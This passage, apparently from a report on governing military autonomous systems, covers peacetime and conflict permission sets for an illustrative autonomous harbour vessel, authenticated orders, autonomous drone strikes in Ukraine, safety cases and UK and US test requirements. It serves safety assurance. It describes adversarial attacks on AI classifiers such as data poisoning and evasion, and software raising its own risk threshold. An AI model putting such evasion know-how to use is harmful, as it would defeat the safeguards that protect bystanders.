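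Clause 4 of the bill would let defence personnel use approved equipment against drones involved in offences. Someone as senior as a chief constable would have to authorise this, with a review process to check that the authorisation was appropriate in the interests of national security. This applies the rule about senior risk owners to a power that could also affect bystanders, for example if a jammed drone fell on a street. But a drone can cross a base in a minute, which is too little time to get approval from such a senior officer. The officer would probably have to give permission in advance, for a stated place, period and type of equipment.

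The bill was still in the House of Lords when Forces News published *Armed Forces Bill*, so a base commander should check whether the power is in force before relying on it. The bill would also let the ministry recall reservists for "warlike preparations", according to the Ministry of Defence's *New Defence Housing Service to transform housing for forces families*. These powers address separate problems and do not create a general legal state between peace and war in which a commander may accept wartime risks.

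Peacekeeping cases suggest how courts may treat people who have to act in situations between peace and conflict. British soldiers on a peacekeeping operation in Kosovo shot and killed two civilians, and in *Bici v Ministry of Defence* (2004) the judge held that the soldiers had owed them a duty of care. He allowed for the difficulty of the soldiers' work when deciding how much care to expect, but he did not remove the duty. When the UK Supreme Court discussed the case in *Smith*, Lord Mance said that soldiers' duties to civilians in peacekeeping raised different considerations from the claims before him.

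The same approach would suit the harbour. On the night of the unlit boats, the commander can send the autonomous vessel instead of a crew, keep it slow, stop the ferries if she has the authority, and call the police. People would judge her choices by what she could have known at the time. The vessel would still have to avoid every swimmer and would not be allowed to threaten force.

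## Changing the limits when conflict begins and ends

A navy can prepare a second set of permissions in peacetime, so that a commander only has to order the switch when conflict begins. A harbour commander who may need night patrols in a war, for example, should not have to work out the limits for them on the first night. Armed forces already do something similar with air-defence weapons and with aircraft that must fly outside their normal limits.

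### The procedure

The change takes six steps:

1. Prepare each alternative set of permissions in peacetime. Engineers test it, lawyers review it, and the risk owner decides whether to accept its risk.
2. Name the person who may activate each set, and a deputy.
3. Authenticate the order, so that each unit can check who sent it and that nobody has altered or reused it.
4. Confirm that every unit has received the order before it takes effect.
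5. Set an expiry, and store it on board so that it works without a radio link.
6. Restore the old limits afterwards, and check that every unit is back on them.

The team should prepare one complete set of permissions for peacetime and another for conflict, rather than a separate switch for each limit. It then has only two combinations to test. Separate switches for five of the harbour vessel's limits would allow 32 combinations (2⁵), and no team is likely to test them all. Eight of the 32 would send the vessel out unlit at full daytime speed.

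Preparation also lets the risk owner decide in advance whether the conflict set is acceptable, and on what conditions. When conflict begins, the commander decides whether those conditions hold, but she cannot add permissions of her own.

Without a prepared set of limits, she would have to tell the operator by radio to turn off the lights and patrol further out. Nobody would have checked how far ahead the vessel can detect a swimmer in the dark, and the operator would never have practised running it this way. Offshore oil and gas operators face a similar choice when a safety system is impaired and they want to keep working. *Operational Risk Assessment*, guidance from the Australian regulator NOPSEMA, says that planning for such cases early is likely to produce more considered assessments and better safety outcomes than assessing them when the problem arises. This is the regulator's judgment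 rather than a measured result, but it plausibly applies to a watch room at two in the morning as well.

Improvising can, however, deal with situations the planners didn't foresee, so a navy also needs a quick way to make unplanned changes. Anyone in charge of a vessel could tighten its limits at once. The commander would need the risk owner or a duty deputy to agree by telephone before loosening them beyond the prepared set. Any such loosening would need a written reason and would expire after a few hours.

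### Weapons control status

Air-defence crews work under one of three weapons control statuses, which a senior air-defence commander can change with a short order:

| Status | What the crew may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order |
| Weapons tight | Only aircraft that the crew has positively identified as hostile |
| Weapons free | Any aircraft that the crew has not positively identified as friendly |

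The main difference between weapons tight and weapons free is how they treat unidentified aircraft. Suppose a crew is tracking 100 aircraft and has identified 80 as friendly and 5 as hostile. Under weapons tight it may fire only at the 5 hostile aircraft, but under weapons free it may also fire at the 15 unidentified ones. If 12 of those 15 are friendly aircraft with faulty equipment, moving to weapons free endangers them so that the crew can fire at 3 more enemies. In a massed attack, most of the unidentified aircraft might be hostile.

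The status does not change the rules of engagement, the law of armed conflict or the criteria for identifying an aircraft as hostile. Commanders can set different statuses for different kinds of aircraft, such as free for drones and tight for jets. In American practice, a lower commander may impose a stricter status on her own units but not a looser one.

This is a good model for autonomous systems because crews can learn three short orders thoroughly. But it relies on people to judge each aircraft. Software under weapons free will fire whenever its conditions are met, even if something looks odd enough that a crew would hold fire. The self-defence exception is also wide. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 believed it was defending itself, so a stricter status alone might not have prevented the shootdown.

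A navy naming its own sets of permissions should also avoid names that are easy to confuse. "Weapons hold", for example, is a status, while "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop an engagement already under way.

### Flying outside a normal clearance

Most British military aircraft fly under a release to service, a document that sets out their permitted configurations and operating limits. The smallest drones have a simpler letter instead. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates British military flying, says these limits apply in all conditions, from peacetime training to operations. The outbreak of war therefore does not widen them.

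The MAA's draft *Release To Service and Equipment Not Basic to the Air System*, issued for comment in 2025, requires an operational emergency clearance for any proposed use that would probably put lives at more risk than the aircraft's design safety target allows. An engineering authority analyses the hazards, and the release authority authorises the clearance. Crews may not use it until the operating duty holder has reviewed the safety statement and enabled the clearance for a given activity and a defined period.

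Crews may fly under the clearance only in the face of actual or potential enemy action, in other life-threatening emergencies, in training for either, or in trials and evaluations for contingency planning. Training flights let crews practise the procedure before they use it in combat. The clearance must be reviewed at least every 12 months. It changes only the limits it names, and the rest of the release stays in force.

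The MAA also has a clearance with limited evidence, for cases where the safety assessment is incomplete but the available evidence suggests the aircraft still meets its safety target. It normally lasts no more than five years. The harbour team would benefit from the same distinction. If 20 hours of night trials have gone well, the vessel may be as safe by night as by day, but there is little evidence. If the trials show it is more dangerous by night, the risk owner has to accept a known extra risk. If both cases were labelled "temporary approval", the commander could not tell from the label which one applied.

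The MAA published Issue 9 of *Regulatory Article (RA) 1300*, a rule that dates from 2014, on 28 November 2025. Its notice lists the same changes as the draft, and anyone seeking a clearance should work from this final version. The MAA's *2000 Series (FLY) Regulatory Articles (RA)* (2025) states that its rules allow for preparing and carrying out contingency plans, so such plans are a normal part of the system.

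### The harbour vessel's conflict settings

Suppose that the navy has tested the harbour vessel at night in a closed basin, and found that its sensors reliably detect a swimmer at 80 metres, compared with 150 metres by day. The team then writes this conflict set for night patrols (all figures are illustrative):

| Entry | Peacetime | Conflict, at night | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|---|
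| Area | Basin only | Basin and public channel | The authorities have closed the channel to other traffic |
| Speed | Up to 10 m/s | Up to 7 m/s | Night trials are complete |
| Lights | On, as the collision rules require | Off | Lawyers agree; the fishing fleet has had a warning |
| Transponder | On | Off; encrypted position sent instead | Every armed post nearby can see that position |
| Closest approach without approval | 50 m | 100 m | None |
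| Expiry | Six hours, or dusk if sooner | Six hours; commander may renew for three days | The risk owner approves anything longer |

*Area.* The vessel may enter the channel only because the authorities have closed it. If they reopen it, the permission has to end, even if the six hours have not run out.

The speed limit is lower in conflict than in peacetime. From 10 metres a second the vessel needs 120 metres to stop, so if it first detected a swimmer at 80 metres, it would still be moving at about 6 metres a second when it reached him. From 7 metres a second it needs 63 metres, so it would stop before reaching him.

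Turning off the vessel's lights makes it harder for an enemy to find but raises the risk of a collision with a fishing boat. Warships may sometimes sail unlit in armed conflict, but the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew, and this vessel has none. A lawyer should settle whether the vessel qualifies for that exception before the navy relies on it.

An autonomous vessel's transponder broadcasts its name and position to anyone listening. With the transponder off, a sailor guarding a moored warship could mistake the vessel for an intruder and open fire, so the navy must make sure that friendly units receive the vessel's position over an encrypted link. If that link fails, the vessel can turn its transponder back on and risk attracting the enemy, or leave it off and risk friendly fire. The commander should decide before the patrol which of these the vessel will do.

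By day the vessel slows to 5 metres a second near other boats, and at that speed its margin is 50 metres. A skipper who can see the vessel will usually keep clear. At night he may not see it, and if he is approaching at 3 metres a second, he covers another 36 metres in the 12 seconds the vessel takes to stop. The total is 86 metres, which the team rounds up to set a night approach distance of 100 metres.

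The peacetime limits forbid night patrols, so if the conflict limits expire at 02:00, the vessel should be at its berth by then. The trip back from 4 kilometres away takes about 10 minutes at 7 metres a second, so the vessel should start back by 01:45 unless somebody has renewed its authority.

The other permissions stay the same. The vessel must still avoid every floating object, and it may not label anyone "hostile", threaten force or alert armed personnel directly.

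### Mistaken and forged orders

A digital signature lets the vessel check that an order came from the commander's equipment. The order also needs a serial number and a start time, because an adversary could record a genuine order and send it again later. The order should only select a set of permissions already on board. Then an adversary who steals the signing key can choose only between sets that the navy has assessed, though switching the vessel to conflict settings in peacetime would still be dangerous.

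Orders that tighten the limits also need authentication, because an intruder who can forge a "return to berth" order can end the patrol as effectively as sinking the vessel would.

A signature does not protect against a genuine order that is wrong. The commander might select the conflict set for every vessel in the port when she meant to select it for only one. Before she confirms, her screen should describe the effect in plain words, such as "Three vessels will turn off their lights for six hours." A second officer should read that back to her. This takes perhaps 20 seconds, which is acceptable for a patrol but may be too long for missile defence.

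### Units in different states

Suppose each vessel has a 95 per cent chance of receiving an order despite jamming. All three vessels in a group will receive it about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³), and all ten in a larger group only about 60 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the failures are independent, but one jammer may well affect several vessels at once. A vessel that misses the order keeps its peacetime settings. It may report its own unlit partner as an unknown boat, and the watch room may then send an armed crew to meet the partner.

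A two-stage order reduces the risk. The watch room first sends the change with a start time, and each vessel replies with the number of the set it has loaded. If one does not reply, the commander can delay the change or keep that vessel in port. But a reply can get lost too, and so can a reply to the reply. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. The team should therefore also test a mixed group, with some vessels lit and some dark, and make sure the group stays safe for at least a few minutes.

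Aircraft fleets have a slower version of this problem, because engineers modify them one aircraft at a time. The MAA requires separate limits for modified and unmodified aircraft until they all match. Software fleets are harder to track. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, notes that different software versions, AI models and configurations often coexist in such fleets. It calls for engineers to trace which combinations remain valid and to send updates only to those. A conflict set that the navy tested with last year's classifier may be unsafe with this year's.

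### Temporary permissions that become permanent

A commander who renews a six-hour permission four times a day will have renewed it 360 times after 90 days. By then renewing it is a habit, the operators have forgotten the old limits, and the commander has little reason to think the next renewal deserves more attention than the last.

Making each extension harder to get than the last works better than an annual review, where the reviewer can simply renew the permission. In the harbour vessel's conflict set, the commander can renew a permission for three days, and then the decision goes to the risk owner. The risk owner could ask for the number of near misses since the last renewal, and after a month could require the team either to apply for a normal approval or to give up the permission.

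Letting a permission expire can also be dangerous, because a gun that loses its permission to fire in the middle of an attack leaves a ship undefended. For such systems, people in the watch room need a warning well before the permission expires and a quick way to renew it. If the gun may lose contact, somebody has to decide before the mission what it will do when its permission expires.

### When the conflict ends

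Conflicts often end gradually. A ceasefire may hold in one port and fail in another, and politicians may avoid declaring that a war is over. A permission granted "until the end of hostilities" could therefore last for years, which is a good reason to give it an expiry date and time instead.

After ordering the vessels back to their peacetime limits, the watch room has to check that each one reports using those limits, that its lights work after weeks of disuse, and that other boats can receive its transponder signal. The harbour may also have changed. If a sunken barge now lies in the basin, or the fishing fleet has moved to a new quay, the evidence behind the peacetime limits is out of date, and the team should check it before normal patrols resume.

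Some conflict settings may have worked well enough to keep. If three months of night patrols produced good records and few mistakes, the team can use those records to apply for night patrols in peacetime. But it must apply to the people who approve peacetime risks, and they may judge differently once no crew is under fire.

### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

Jamming has created much of the pressure to give drones more permissions in Ukraine, because a drone that depends on its pilot's radio signal fails when the enemy blocks that signal. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, describes Ukrainian units adopting autonomous and semi-autonomous drones that resist jamming. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

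Russia has adapted as well. Its V2U attack drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored images of the terrain. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence thinks this is probably a response to Ukraine's jamming of satellite navigation.

A drone can survive jamming without software choosing its target. Outlook India (2026) points out that a drone can navigate by itself and still need a person to approve what it attacks. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described an intermediate design in which an operator selects an incoming attack drone and orders the engagement, and the interceptor can then complete it by itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that both sides had used machine vision at scale only in this final stage, after a person had chosen the target. Full autonomy was still experimental in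 August 2026.

### The test near Bakhmut

In 2026 the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test that he said had taken place two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report that ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

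The account comes from the manufacturer, who has an interest in showing that his drones work, and Small Wars Journal qualifies it with "if true." If it is accurate, people limited where the drones could attack but not what they could attack there. A medic or a soldier trying to surrender would have been in the same danger as anyone else in the area. The attack was also a one-off test, so it does not show that Ukraine had made such permissions routine.

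### The Zaporizhzhia strike

People were more involved in the July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia, in which a Russian drone killed three civilians, than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. Human operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, according to the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Near the station, the drone's software reportedly selected its target, most likely propane tanks. The drone crashed into a wall on the way in and exploded.

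The parts of this account have different degrees of support:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| An attack on 6 July killed three people at a petrol station | Reported deaths; an early Ukrainian report gave two dead and nine injured |
| Russian drones that struck the city carried small Nvidia computers | Reporters photographed them in two drones, and Nvidia identified the model |
| The drone that killed the three had no link to an operator | Ukrainian investigators, who found no antennas and say that none of the group of about six was transmitting |
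| Its software chose the object | Ukrainian officials and experts, who say they examined the code and saw which targets it could recognise |
| These were the first documented civilian deaths from such a Russian drone | The judgment of one researcher in Washington |

The first two claims are well supported. The other three rest on one newspaper's investigation and on Ukrainian sources, who know the wreckage best but are at war with Russia. Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed the finding. Several outlets have repeated the story, but they draw on the same investigation and do not independently confirm it.

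A missing antenna shows that nobody could steer the drone, but it doesn't show that software chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates also needs no antenna. The evidence that software chose the target is mainly in the code.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is out of contact, liability depends only on what people did before launch. He thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for deaths she did not foresee, because her operators chose a category of target and not a victim. This is a serious obstacle to liability for the crash into the wall, but less of one for the attack as a whole, because people reportedly sent the drone to a petrol station in a city. If the station was a civilian object, selecting it was unlawful whichever tank the software picked.

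The strike also shows that no procedure can change a drone's permissions after launch if the drone has no receiver. If a truce began at 18:00, a drone that took off at 17:40 for a 40-minute flight could still attack at 18:20. The only way to prevent this is to program a latest attack time into the drone before launch, and to choose an earlier time when a truce seems likely.

### Loosening limits before a conflict

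Governments also loosen limits in peacetime. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a memorandum that cancelled earlier restrictions on how American forces bought small drones. He let colonels and navy captains decide to buy and test them, which more senior officials had often decided before, and told the services to treat the smallest ones as consumable supplies rather than durable equipment. He also wanted units to train with drones the way they would expect to fight.

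The case for doing this in peacetime is strong. A unit that first receives drones when fighting starts will use them badly, and losing a cheap drone in training does little harm. The memorandum also left Directive 3000.09 in force, so it did not let a colonel approve a weapon that selects its own targets.

Unlike an operational emergency clearance, it is a standing change that doesn't begin or end with a particular conflict. That is reasonable for paperwork on cheap drones, but for limits that protect bystanders, it means accepting wartime risk in peacetime. British officials are considering a larger step, dropping the requirement that people always choose targets, according to Semafor. One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That may be true, but it is a reason to prepare such a permission for a war against those adversaries, not necessarily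 to use it before one.

### Should software adjust the risk threshold?

A person must order all the changes described so far. Sofia and colleagues propose that defence systems also adjust their "risk-acceptance thresholds" while running. They argue that many civilian machines stop in unfamiliar conditions, but in defence stopping can make the mission fail. A system should therefore be able to continue in a degraded state and accept a different level of risk.

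It helps to separate the estimate of a risk from the threshold for accepting it. Suppose that the harbour vessel may pass another boat only if it estimates the chance of a collision at no more than 1 in 100,000. Spray on the camera raises the estimate to 1 in 20,000, so the vessel turns away. Here the software has updated only its estimate, which is its job. If it instead raised the threshold to 1 in 10,000 because it suspected an intruder, it would go ahead. Over 2,000 passes at the threshold, the expected number of collisions would rise from 0.02 to 0.2. (These figures are illustrative.)

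It is unclear who would have accepted the extra risk. Software cannot accept it, because software cannot be held accountable for the result. The operator may not know about the added risk, and the risk owner agreed to a lower figure. Sofia and colleagues acknowledge that classical safety engineering has no settled answer to who stays responsible once a system acts autonomously.

The proposal is easier to defend if people set a ceiling on the threshold. Suppose the risk owner lets the software choose any threshold up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision per pass, for at most 100 passes in each six-hour authorisation. The expected number of collisions is then at most 0.01 per authorisation, and she can answer for that risk because she accepted it in advance. But this limit holds only if the vessel's estimates are right. If they understate the danger by a factor of five, the expected number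 could reach 0.05. The estimates are also likely to be worst in the confused conditions that would lead the software to raise the threshold.

The ceiling should also depend on a human decision that conflict has begun. Software that wrongly concluded once a month that the harbour was under attack would relax the vessel's limits among ordinary ferries each time, and an adversary could provoke the same change with a few fast boats and a jammer. The best argument against requiring a human decision is that jamming may stop the commander from sending it to the vessel. She can largely avoid this problem by giving authorisation in advance. When an attack seems likely, she can allow the vessel to use the higher ceiling during the next six hours if its link fails and radar confirms that boats are approaching.

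Software can tighten a threshold without any of this, as long as the tighter setting is safe in the circumstances. Sofia and colleagues say the fallback for a system out of contact should be "bounded, cautious by default", and should hand control back to the operator once contact or confidence returns. This suits the harbour vessel, but is hard to reconcile with software that takes more risk on its own when it loses contact.

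## Gathering and judging the evidence

The harbour vessel's conflict settings depend on a claim that its sensors detect a swimmer at 80 metres in the dark. At its night speed limit of 7 metres a second, the vessel needs 63 metres to stop, so it will hit the swimmer if the true detection distance is 50 metres. The team sets out claims like this and their evidence in a safety case. A reviewer who did not build the vessel then has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

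### A safety case for several sets of permissions

A safety case starts with an overall claim and breaks it into smaller ones that people can test. For the harbour vessel, the overall claim might be that this version of its software is acceptably safe for patrolling this basin. If the team stopped there, it could support the claim with hundreds of ordinary daytime patrols and say almost nothing about the night. Each set of permissions therefore needs a claim of its own, as do the changes between sets and the vessel's behaviour outside its operational design domain (ODD):

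| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime set: by day, the vessel avoids people and boats and stays in the basin | Daytime trials, some of them close to the 2 km visibility limit | A common type of boat that it fails to detect |
| Conflict set: at night and unlit, it does the same in the basin and the closed channel | Night trials; drills with the armed posts ashore | A swimmer it first detects at less than 63 m |
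| Changes: it stays safe while moving between the sets, in either direction | Trials in which the order arrives at awkward moments | A moment when it combines the speed of one set with the lights of the other |
| Outside the ODD: it notices that it has left the ODD, and reaches safety | Trials in fog and with sensors switched off | A condition that it does not notice |

The UK Ministry of Defence does not prescribe this layout, but it requires teams to analyse safety risks unique to AI, include them in the wider safety case, and assess the effects on people in every mode.

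Teams can easily overlook the changes. Suppose that the order to adopt the conflict set arrives at dusk, while the vessel is moving at 10 metres a second. If it turns off its lights at once, it will still need 6 seconds and 51 metres to slow to 7 metres a second. During that time it is both unlit and too fast to stop for a swimmer 80 metres away. Trials of each set alone would miss this fault. The vessel should slow down before it turns off its lights, and on returning to the peacetime set it should turn them on before it speeds up. (All figures for the vessel are illustrative.)

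With one normal mode and five degraded modes in each set, the vessel can be in 12 states, which allows 132 different changes from one state to another (12 × 11). Many of these are harmless or impossible, but the team has to show which ones. In his article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli suggests a useful test in which testers jam a weapon and plot its permissions over time, to check that each one disappears when it should and does not return too early. He notes that American policy already requires tests in degraded states but does not make this plot a standard measurement.

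Evidence about leaving the ODD has to cover both the alarm and what the vessel does afterwards. If fog closes in when the vessel is 3 kilometres from its berth, it must travel home in visibility it isn't approved for. The team could test that trip in thick fog with a crewed boat alongside, keeping the vessel to 2 metres a second so that it can stop in 8 metres.

All four claims also assume that the onboard monitor has the vessel's correct position, so one undetected navigation fault could invalidate them all. Listing such shared assumptions once, at the top of the case, makes it harder to count the same unproved assumption as four separate reasons for confidence.

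### What the British directive demands

JSP 936 distinguishes verification, which shows that an AI component meets its written requirements, from validation, which shows that it meets its users' needs. A classifier that labels 98 per cent of boats correctly may meet its written requirement, but it does not meet the watch room's needs if the 2 per cent it mislabels are the boats that intruders use.

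The UK Ministry of Defence requires separate data for training the AI, testing it during development, and verification by an independent team. Where possible, that team should collect its own data, with examples inside, on and beyond the boundaries of the ODD. Otherwise the score can overstate how well the AI performs. If the supplier films the harbour for one afternoon and divides the frames at random, nearly identical pictures of the same ferry will end up in both the training and verification data, and the classifier will score well by recognising a ferry it was trained on.

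Teams must also analyse any differences between the test system and the one that goes into service. Suppose the supplier tested the vessel's software on a fast computer ashore, and the smaller computer on board takes a second longer to react. At 10 metres a second, the vessel then needs another 10 metres to stop.

Testing continues once the system is in use. People must check that the surroundings stay within the ODD and monitor the AI's performance at an appropriate rate, which depends on how quickly errors show up. Suppose the vessel labels 50 boats a day and gets one in 50 wrong, and someone checks its labels against ferry timetables and patrol crews' reports. Watch-room staff should expect about seven errors a week. An alarm set at 13 errors a week would go off by chance in about one week in 37. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in about 64 per cent of weeks, so staff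 would probably notice within a fortnight. With five boats a day, the same change could go unnoticed for months. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the UK Ministry of Defence requires people to withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

After an update, the team must test the old behaviour as well as the new. One reason is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an earlier skill while learning another. If the supplier retrains the classifier to recognise kayaks, the classifier may start to miss mooring buoys. Rerunning the old tests, which engineers call regression testing, would catch that. The team must also show that performance is still satisfactory after a substantial change to the equipment that runs the AI, such as a new processor.

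Finally, the team has to compare the AI with whatever it replaces. The UK Ministry of Defence says teams may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. For example, software that plans a vehicle's route should fail no more often than the person who used to do the planning. Where existing performance targets are still acceptable, the ministry suggests aiming for performance that is "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE).

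"Globally" presumably allows a system to be worse at one part of a job if it is better at another, but the directive gives no method for weighing the two. A vessel that spots twice as many swimmers as a crewed boat but half as many kayaks might pass or fail, depending on how the evaluator weighs them. The comparison can also leave out tasks that nobody listed, such as pulling a drowning sailor out of the water, which a patrol crew can do and the autonomous vessel cannot.

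The ministry accepts that some systems can tolerate individual errors if the overall outcome is acceptable, as when the harbour vessel mislabels a kayak but still steers around it. But it also recognises "assurance risk", which arises because convincing evidence about AI is hard to gather. Where this risk is too great, teams must not use AI.

### What the American manual adds

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how test organisations should evaluate AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic operational conditions. It is more specific than JSP 936 about deliberate attack. Tests of how well a system survives an enemy must include:

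- data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that the AI learns from;
- evasion, in which someone deceives the AI, for instance by draping a speedboat in fishing nets;
- interrogation, or querying the system to learn about it;
- extraction, or using AI techniques to retrieve information from data.

Testers must also plan for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits. They must combine live trials with simulation to explore failures and degraded states safely. For example, the real harbour vessel could manoeuvre in an empty basin while its software receives false radar signals from a simulated ferry, so that a wrong turn would hurt nobody.

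The department also requires an independent set of test data that shares no items with the developers' data and that testers withhold from the developers. It must be representative of operations and include unfamiliar examples. Program managers must give the testers access to the training data so that the testers can measure how much it differs from the test data. For the harbour vessel, the contract would have to secure that access before the supplier delivered anything.

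Testing also covers the operator. The Department of Defense wants evidence on whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected range of performance, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. A team could show operators a vessel that slowly drifts off its route during a quiet shift, and record how many notice and how long they take.

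Once a system is in service, testers must support monitoring measures such as automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version is also a change, so the team needs to check that that version still works with the current sensors and permissions.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It leaves a large gap because it does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. The Department of Defense plans to add these when test procedures mature. For now, the manual would normally cover a boat classifier but not a route planner trained by reinforcement learning. JSP 936 lists reinforcement learning in autonomous systems among its examples of AI in scope, but gives less detail on how to test it.

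The Department of Defense (2026) also has a guidebook on testing autonomous systems during development. The department explains that these systems must be evaluated repeatedly as their capabilities grow, because they have to act independently in contested environments.

### How many trials are enough?

No team can test every situation a system might meet. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. A team can instead run a sample of missions and calculate which failure rates the results rule out.

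Suppose that each mission fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below p, the team needs enough clean missions to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
       n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)
       n ≈ 3 ÷ p     when p is small
```

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995, or about 3,000. The table also gives the number of missions needed if one of them fails, and the time that ten vessels would take to complete the clean run at one mission a day each:

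| Failure rate to rule out | Missions, no failures | Missions, one failure | Time for ten vessels, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 8 years |

Small trials are weak evidence that a system is reliable. Twenty hours of night trials without a failure amount to about three six-hour patrols, which can rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent per patrol, at 95 per cent confidence.

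"95 per cent confidence" means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, the vessel would complete 3,000 missions without a failure at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the vessel has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. A good system can also fail the test. If the true rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the permitted maximum, the chance of at least one failure in 3,000 missions is about 63 per cent. The team should therefore decide beforehand how many missions to run and how many failures to allow. If it continues until it gets a long run without a failure, the calculation no longer holds.

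The missions must be independent and representative. If ten vessels patrol the same basin in the same fog, their ten results all come from a single sample of fog. Strictly, each software update also restarts the count. If the supplier updates the vessel every six weeks, ten vessels complete only 420 missions with each version, enough to rule out failure rates above about 1 in 140. The team can carry over older evidence only if it can show that the update did not affect the behaviour in question.

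Deaths are too rare to count this way. The peacetime comparison with a crewed boat uses a figure of 0.00001 deaths an hour. To show directly that the vessel causes fewer, the team would need 300,000 hours without a death, which would take one vessel 34 years of running day and night.

Staged encounters can shorten this greatly. Suppose a swimmer ends up in the vessel's path once in every 1,000 hours of patrol. If the vessel hits fewer than 1 in 100 of those swimmers, it causes fewer than 0.00001 deaths an hour, even if every collision kills. To show that the collision rate is that low, the team needs about 300 encounters with a floating dummy without a collision, which takes a month at ten a day. The result also depends on an accurate estimate of how often swimmers appear. If summer crowds put one in the vessel's path every 100 hours, the same trials support a limit of only 0.0001 deaths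 an hour, which is ten times higher.

### Peacetime trials and wartime conditions

A risk owner who accepts more risk in conflict needs fewer test missions. If the limit on failed missions rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the number of failure-free missions needed falls from 3,000 to 300. But those 300 missions have to resemble missions in conflict.

Suppose someone jams satellite navigation during a fifth of wartime patrols, and the vessel fails in one in ten of those patrols but never otherwise. Its wartime failure rate is then 1 in 50, twice the limit. If the team ran all 300 trials without jamming, it would see no failures and wrongly conclude that the vessel met the limit. Another 3,000 trials without jamming would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. Sixty trials under jamming would almost certainly expose the fault, since the chance of seeing no failures in them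 is about 0.2 per cent.

Testers should therefore divide their trials among the conditions that matter, including the rare ones, and report each result separately. An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 947 of 950 boats in good light, and 33 of 50 that approach out of a low sun. It is right 98 per cent of the time overall, but it gets a third of the boats in low sun wrong. An intruder can choose to approach out of a low sun, even though ordinary skippers rarely do.

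### Simulation, adversarial trials, staged release and field data

Trials at sea are slow, so teams supplement them with other kinds of evidence:

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software handles thousands of rare or dangerous situations | How it handles anything the simulator leaves out |
| Adversarial trials | That a weakness exists, and how someone could exploit it | How often failures happen, or that no other weakness exists |
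| Staged release | How the system behaves among real people, with few of them exposed | That the next, harder stage is safe |
| Field data | Faults and surroundings that nobody planned for | The errors that nobody noticed or recorded |

A simulator can run 100,000 harbour missions in a weekend, and the formula would give a failure rate below 1 in 33,000, but that figure applies only to the simulated harbour. If the simulator draws every kayak with a clean outline and no spray, the real vessel may do far worse. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that AI may respond to different features of synthetic data than a person would, so a picture that looks convincing to an engineer may mislead the classifier. The team can check the simulator by recreating some real trials in it. If the real vessel stopped 30 metres short of a dummy and the simulated one stopped 60 metres short, the simulator needs work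 before anyone relies on its results.

In an adversarial trial, a crew tries to defeat the vessel with decoys, jamming and awkward manoeuvres. Because the crew looks for the worst cases, its success rate does not estimate how often the vessel would fail in ordinary use. If the crew finds nothing, the reviewer should ask how long it tried and how much it knew. A two-day trial without access to the software is a weak test, because a smuggler could watch the vessel all summer. Sofia and colleagues argue that methods proven in industries such as car-making now need validation under adversarial conditions, and list adversarial tests among the first steps, for 2026 and 2027.

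In a staged release, the team might start by running one vessel in daylight among navy boats, then add ferries, and open the basin to swimmers last. This limits the harm while people learn. But a month without incident among ferries is weak evidence that the vessel will be safe around swimmers, who are smaller, slower and lower in the water. Each stage therefore needs its own evidence and a rule, written beforehand, for when to stop.

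Field data come from real conditions, but they record some failures less reliably than others. If an autonomous vessel labels an intruder "fishing boat" and lets it pass, there may be no record of the intrusion, whereas a collision produces a report. If operators often step in early, the logs will also show few collisions without showing what the vessel would have done unaided. Logs should record every intervention, and someone should review a sample of the hours in which nothing was reported.

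### The US Navy's boat trials in 2025

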